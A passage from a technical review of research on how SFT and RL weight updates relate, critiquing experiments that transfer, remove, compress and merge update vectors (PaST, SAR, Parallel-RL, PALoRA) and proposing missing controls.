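With 3,584 outputs and a participation ratio of 19, the chance level for the cosine between the signals Ah and Bh is 0.004. This is 14 times the chance level for the cosine between the updates, but the signals are still nearly at right angles. They overlap strongly only if both updates map the strong input directions to similar outputs. Tang and colleagues could check this by running a few thousand tokens through their models and computing the cosine between Ah and Bh in each layer.

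Ilharco and colleagues could add nearly orthogonal task vectors with little loss at first, which is consistent with the weaker claim. Qi and colleagues suggest that orthogonal updates may make merging more reliable, but they didn't test this.

Low interference would help developers who want to combine updates, but two updates can give a model the same skill without interfering with each other.

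## Intervention experiments: moving, removing and merging updates

To find out what an update does, researchers have to add it to a model or remove it, then measure the model's behaviour. For SFT and RL, a complete test would compare four models: the original, one with only the SFT update, one with only the RL update, and one with both. If the two updates have separate functions, each should have the same effect whether or not the other is present. The experiments so far cover parts of this design.

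### Moving a skill vector to new documents

Tang and colleagues call their method Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST). The skill vector v is the RL update from one set of source documents, and they add it at full strength to a model that has learned new documents through SFT alone:

> v = source model after RL − source model after SFT
>
> final model = target model after SFT + v

The best results mostly come from two rounds. The second round fine-tunes the original model on new source documents, adds the vector from the first round, continues with RL, and subtracts the new SFT weights. The final vector therefore includes the changes from both RL runs.

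| Test | SFT only | SFT and skill vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| SQuAD, 200 passages together | 50.6% | 58.7% |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages together | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| LooGLE, 50 long documents | 30.1% | 38.1% |
| ToolBench, 20 tool categories | 21.9% | 32.2% |

An RL update can be useful outside the model it came from. For ToolBench, the vector came from RL on a single category, film-related tools, and it raised the success rate in all 20 other categories. On ten LooGLE documents, adding the vector worked about as well as 75 steps of RL on the target documents themselves (44.6% against 44.0%). That RL took 72 minutes per document on eight GPUs.

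It is less clear that the vector contains a skill that SFT can't teach. On SQuAD, the vector's advantage shrinks when the SFT stage has better data. SFT on additional text written by GPT-4.1, without the skill vector, reached 59.4% with 200 passages and 49.2% with 2,067 passages, the latter matching PaST. PaST was clearly better only in the single-passage test, at 56.9% against 46.3%.

The main comparisons also leave out one of the four models, the original with only the skill vector added. This matters because the original model already answers 32.7% of the SQuAD questions without having seen the passages. If the vector alone raised that to 50%, much of the gain would come from better use of what the model learned in pretraining, not from the new documents.

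These comparisons also don't include a random vector of the same length or a vector made with SFT. The random vector would probably do nothing, as in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments with toxic text. The SFT vector is the more serious test. On SQuAD, RL trained the source model on questions, whereas the target model learned from passages and statements that follow from them, so part of the vector's benefit may simply be practice at answering questions. We could check this by fine-tuning the source SFT model on correct answers to the same questions and using that update as the vector. If it transferred equally well, the skill would not depend on RL. This objection is weaker for LooGLE, where the target SFT already included practice questions.

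The transfer results also can't show that the right angle between the updates matters, because no comparison uses a vector at a different angle.

### Adding the vector before or after SFT

Tang and colleagues tested the order of the two steps on the first ten LooGLE test documents:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on the target documents only | 32.9% |
| SFT, then add the skill vector | 44.6% |
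| Add the skill vector, then SFT | 36.5% |
| SFT starting from the source RL model | 30.3% |

If θ is the original model and A is the update from SFT on the target documents, the best method gives θ + A + v. Adding the vector v before SFT gives θ + v + A′, where A′ is the update SFT produces when it starts from θ + v. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the two final models differ only by A′ − A.

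When SFT started from a model that already contained the skill vector, the gain over plain SFT fell from 11.7 points to 3.6. This suggests that the skill and the knowledge are not cleanly separate. If they were, SFT should teach the documents equally well from either starting point and leave the skill intact. Fine-tuning the source RL model, which contains both the skill vector and the source SFT update, on the new documents left no gain.

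Tang and colleagues suggest that later SFT shifts the weights and misaligns the skill. This is plausible, but it means learning new facts can damage the skill, which is hard to reconcile with functional independence. The damage may be ordinary forgetting, which could affect almost any ability during further fine-tuning. The test is also small, and the vector helped more on these ten documents than on all 50, where the gain was 8 points.

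We could learn more from the weights of the two final models by computing

> share of v that SFT removed = −(A′ − A) · v / ‖v‖²

A value near 1 would mean that SFT had erased the skill vector from the weights, while a value near 0 would mean that the vector was still there but no longer had its full effect. The angle alone wouldn't show which had happened, just as it wouldn't show whether RL reverses SFT.

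### Subtracting two parallel models

Tang and colleagues describe *Reasoning Vectors* (2025), by Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, as the closest earlier method. It also takes the difference between an RL model and an SFT model, but both come from separate runs that started from the same base model and used the same data. If A is the SFT update and B is the RL update, the vector is

> (θ + B) − (θ + A) = B − A

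In PaST, the subtraction cancels the source SFT update. Here it leaves that update in the vector with its sign reversed, so adding the vector adds the RL update and subtracts the SFT update.

In the difference B − A, the SFT update A can be much larger than the RL update B. In the parallel runs by Yuan and colleagues, the SFT update was about 30 times as long as the RL update. If two such updates were perpendicular, B − A would have a cosine of 0.999 with −A and only 0.03 with B, whereas both cosines would be 0.71 if the updates were equally long. When A is this much longer, adding B − A to a model might improve it mainly by reversing some harm from SFT.

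Adding the RL update B and the negated SFT update −A to the recipient separately would show which of them helps. The recipient also has to differ from the SFT model used in the subtraction, θ + A, because adding B − A to that model gives the RL model, θ + B.

### Removing the diagonal part of an update

Qi and colleagues split updates into diagonal (rescaled routes), off-diagonal (reconnected routes) and out-of-frame (new directions) parts. They add selected parts back to the starting model and measure the resulting model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

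Of the 28 updates tested, 25 raised the average score by at least one point when applied in full. For 24 of those 25, leaving out the diagonal part kept the score within 4.3 points of the full model's. But the diagonal part holds at most 1.1% of the squared length in all but two of the updates, so leaving it out usually changes the update very little.

The two exceptions are both SFT updates. For these, Qi and colleagues also removed a random part of the same length from within the pretrained frame:

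| SFT update | Full update | Without the diagonal | Without a random part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | 60.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49.2 | 28.9 | 44.2 |

Removing the diagonal part did less harm than removing a random part for Klear-Reasoner, but much more harm for the distilled model. Without its diagonal part, the distilled model repeatedly revised its reasoning and often never gave a final answer. It wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. We can't determine from two cases with opposite results whether the diagonal part is generally unimportant, and the control includes no RL update.

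### Perpendicular parts with the same ability

The results for the other two parts bear more directly on functional separation. Qi and colleagues report each score as a percentage of the full model's score, which makes the parts look more effective than they are when the starting model is already good. Klear-Reasoner's off-diagonal RL part reaches 97% of the final score, but the SFT model reached 84% before any RL. The table therefore includes the starting scores:

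| RL update | Before | Off-diagonal only | Out-of-frame only | Both | Full update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-7B, from the base model | 9.6 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B, after SFT | 60.4 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO, from the base model | 35.8 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| Eurus-2-7B, after SFT | 35.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 44.2 |
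| Eurus-2-7B, from the base model | 35.8 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after SFT (DPO and RL) | 61.1 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 68.2 |

For MiMo, the off-diagonal part alone adds 27 points and the out-of-frame part alone adds 30, but together they add only 38. Much of their effect must therefore overlap, even though the two parts are exactly perpendicular. Klear-Reasoner shows the same pattern.

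In other cases, such as Olmo 3, the separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain. This doesn't show that the two parts add different abilities either, since each could be a weaker version of the same change. We could test this by checking whether the model solves different problems with each part alone, and by comparing each part with the full update scaled down to the same length. Splitting the update at random into two perpendicular parts would show whether the pretrained frame matters for this result.

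Small differences in these scores mean little. In most of the RL updates, the diagonal part is at most about 3% as long as the whole update, so adding only this part should barely change the starting model's behavior. The resulting score usually differs from the listed starting score by less than three points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. But for the two RL runs that start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the diagonal-only models score 41.0 and 40.3, while the listed starting score is 49.2. That starting score may come from a slightly different setup, which would also explain why the off-diagonal part of one of these runs, DeepScaleR, appears to make the model worse, with a score of 43.8.

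In some SFT updates, the parts depend on each other instead, so testing them separately can make a useful part look harmful. Klear-Reasoner's SFT raised the base model's score from 21.2 to 60.4. On their own, the off-diagonal part lowered the score to 9.5 and the out-of-frame part to 9.7, but together they raised it to 56.1.

These are parts of a single update, so they don't test whether SFT and RL have separate functions. They do show that perpendicular changes to the same matrices can duplicate each other's effects or be useless without each other. A direct test would subtract only the SFT update from a released model that went through SFT and then RL. This would leave the base model plus the RL update, a combination missing from the PaST comparisons. If the RL update improved the base model as much as it improved the SFT model, that would be good evidence that the skill doesn't depend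 on the SFT update. The test requires no training, because the weights are already public.

### Keeping only the strongest part of an RL update

In *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) test whether a small part of an RL update is enough. Their method, Subspace-Aligned Rewiring (SAR), keeps the update's strongest routes, up to a chosen share of the maximum rank. It then removes whatever lies outside the pretrained matrix's frame. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 32 answers per problem:

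| RL model | Before RL | Full RL update | After SAR | Rank kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 31.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 1% |
| Polaris 4B | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 10% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% | 1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RL from the base model | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 30% |

SAR keeps between 87% and 99% of the gain in these tests, but only 75% for Polaris on the following year's problems. Still, these are large shares for such a small part of the update, and they are consistent with the low stable rank of RL updates in other released models.

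Zhang and colleagues interpret the pretrained directions as basic skills that RL connects in new ways. The controls only partly support this interpretation. For DeepScaleR, keeping the strongest routes without the projection onto the pretrained frame gave similar accuracy on single answers, so the projection contributed little there. Replacing the pretrained frame with a random one gave 36.7% accuracy, which still preserved more than half of the gain.

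They see the main benefit of the projection when the model gets many attempts at each problem. With 256 attempts, the SAR version of DeepScaleR solved 26 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with 25 for the full RL model. With 32 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 28 after SAR, 26 without the projection and 27 with the full update. Differences of one or two problems are weak evidence that the removed part was suppressing anything.

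The results for DeepScaleR also look inconsistent with those of Qi and colleagues, who found that the out-of-frame part alone scored 51.7, almost the same as the full update's 51.8. Zhang and colleagues discard that part and lose almost nothing. The benchmarks and sampling settings differ, but both results could hold if the two parts carry much of the same ability. In that case, the part that SAR keeps is sufficient but not necessary, and it would be wrong to treat the rest as harmful. The missing control would keep only the strongest routes of the discarded part and measure how much of the gain they recover.

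### Does SAR conflict with RL avoiding principal directions?

*The Path Not Taken* claims that RL avoids the principal directions, the strongest directions of each pretrained matrix. If SAR preserved the gain using only the top 1% of those directions, that would be strong evidence against this claim.

The definition of the frame uses all the directions of the pretrained matrix, but the published algorithm can be read as using only the top k, because its first step computes only those. The reported size of the result fits the definition much better. In DeepScaleR, 1% of 1,536 directions is about 15. A matrix of rank 15 that covers all 1,536 directions takes 2 × 15 × 1,536 numbers, or 9.0 million for all 196 matrices, which is the total Zhang and colleagues report. Connections among only the top 15 input and output directions would take 225 numbers per matrix, or about 44,000 in total.

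The 1% almost certainly refers to the rank of the update. The frame includes the weakest pretrained directions as well as the strongest, and the projection removes nothing from a square matrix of full rank. An RL update can therefore lie entirely outside the principal directions and still survive SAR. Testing the claim would require measuring how much of the remaining update's squared length connects the strongest 10% of input directions to the strongest 10% of output directions. For a random update within the frame, that share would be 1%.

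### When the projection fails

SAR worked less well for JustRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 4,000 RL steps. The compressed model scored about 43% on AIME 2024, compared with about 52% for the full model. Zhang and colleagues also found that RL for coding was harder to compress when the starting model hadn't learned the task's conventions, such as how programs should read input and print output. After SFT on code had taught a model these conventions, SAR recovered the full performance of the RL model.

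Their explanation is that if the model already has the necessary abilities, RL mostly reorganises them, and otherwise the model has to learn new behaviour. The higher rank needed for RL from the Olmo 3 base model fits this explanation. If it is right, the content of an RL update depends on what the model learned beforehand, and a skill vector made after thorough SFT may be quite different from one made without it.

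### Merging RL updates for different tasks

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu and colleagues also merge the updates from separate runs on their four tasks, a method they call Parallel-RL. The table shows the average change from the starting model, in points, across six benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate RL models, each tested on its own task | +9.3 | +6.5 |
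| Sum of the four RL updates | +6.6 | +3.3 |
| Average of the four RL updates | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Separate SFT models, each tested on its own task | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| Sum of the four SFT updates | −9.2 | −16.4 |
| Average of the four SFT updates | −8.7 | −16.0 |

RL updates merge far better than SFT updates here. Zhu and colleagues report that the summed RL models retain 94% and 95% of the separate models' performance, but these figures include what the starting model could already do. Summing keeps about 71% of the gain over the starting model for the smaller model and 51% for the larger one. A summed model given a short extra round of training did better than the separate models, but that training could have repaired interference between the updates, so the result doesn't show that they were independent.

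Averaging the updates gives each one only a quarter of its original strength, yet the smaller model keeps nearly as much of the gain as it does with the full sum. Either a quarter of an update is enough for most of its effect, or the updates help with each other's tasks. Adding one update alone at a quarter of its strength would distinguish these explanations.

Update length may also explain much of the contrast with SFT. In the LoRA runs by Zhu and colleagues, SFT updates were nearly 250 times as long as RL updates. If the difference in the merged runs was similarly large, even a quarter of an SFT update would be far longer than a full RL update. A fairer comparison would stop SFT early or lower its learning rate so that both kinds of update had the same length before merging.

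The best evidence for separate functions comes from leaving one RL update out of the sum. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Update left out | Accuracy on its task with all four | Without it | Starting model | Average change on the other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 86.4% | 82.8% | 82.0% | +0.9 |
| Science | 48.0% | 37.5% | 34.9% | −0.1 |
| Logic | 39.0% | 30.0% | 31.0% | +0.9 |
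| Code | 18.4% | 13.1% | 15.0% | +0.6 |

Each time, accuracy on the corresponding task returned almost to its starting level, while accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed. We would expect this if each update carried its own ability. The drops for science and logic are also probably too large to be noise.

But the separation isn't complete. In the earlier LoRA runs, RL on either mathematics or logic alone raised science accuracy above 40%, while the merged model with the mathematics and logic updates but not the science update reaches only 37.5%. The merged models used full fine-tuning, so the runs aren't directly comparable. Still, the benefits to science seem to shrink when the updates are combined, which wouldn't happen if their effects were independent.

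Merging two RL runs on the same task would be a useful control. Their updates might also be nearly perpendicular, but leaving one out should do little harm if the other carries the same ability. That would separate the effect of the angle between updates from the effect of training on different tasks. All four updates in the experiment come from RL, so we can't tell from it whether an RL skill is separate from knowledge learned in SFT.

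Zhang and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a coding model after applying SAR to the mathematics update. At 1.5 billion parameters, the merged model scored 43.4% on AIME 2024 and 32.3% on a coding benchmark, slightly better than the mathematics model's 40.3% on AIME and the coding model's 31.8% on the coding benchmark. But the coding model already scored 39.5% on AIME, so this pair is a poor test of whether two different abilities can coexist. The plain merge used for comparison averages the two updates, which halves each of them. It scored 36.3% on AIME, and we can't tell how much of the difference comes from SAR and how much from the halving.

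### Forcing new knowledge away from a skill

These experiments use whatever angle training happens to produce. In *PALoRA*, Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026) instead force a knowledge update to avoid directions associated with a skill. They first use RL to train only the singular values of the feed-forward matrices on a reasoning task. In each matrix, they select the 64 routes whose strengths changed most. They then teach the model new facts with LoRA and add a penalty to the training loss:

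> penalty = λ × Σ ‖ΔWᵀuᵢ‖²

Here uᵢ are the output directions of the selected routes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty reaches zero, the knowledge update no longer writes to those directions. This is a much stronger condition than a cosine of zero between two updates.

Across Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the method preserved an average of 95% of the first-stage models' reasoning performance, while recall of the new facts remained competitive with other methods. Bilgin and colleagues introduced the penalty because ordinary LoRA training on facts can substantially damage reasoning, which suggests that SFT does not naturally store knowledge separately from skills.

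The control is to apply the same penalty to 64 random output directions. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions, a random update would have only about 1.6% of its squared length in any 64 of them, so avoiding them would barely restrict the update. If the chosen directions protected reasoning much better than random ones, that would be good evidence that they matter for reasoning. This check is worth running because random directions did about as well as selected ones in Ponkshe and colleagues' removal test for safety.
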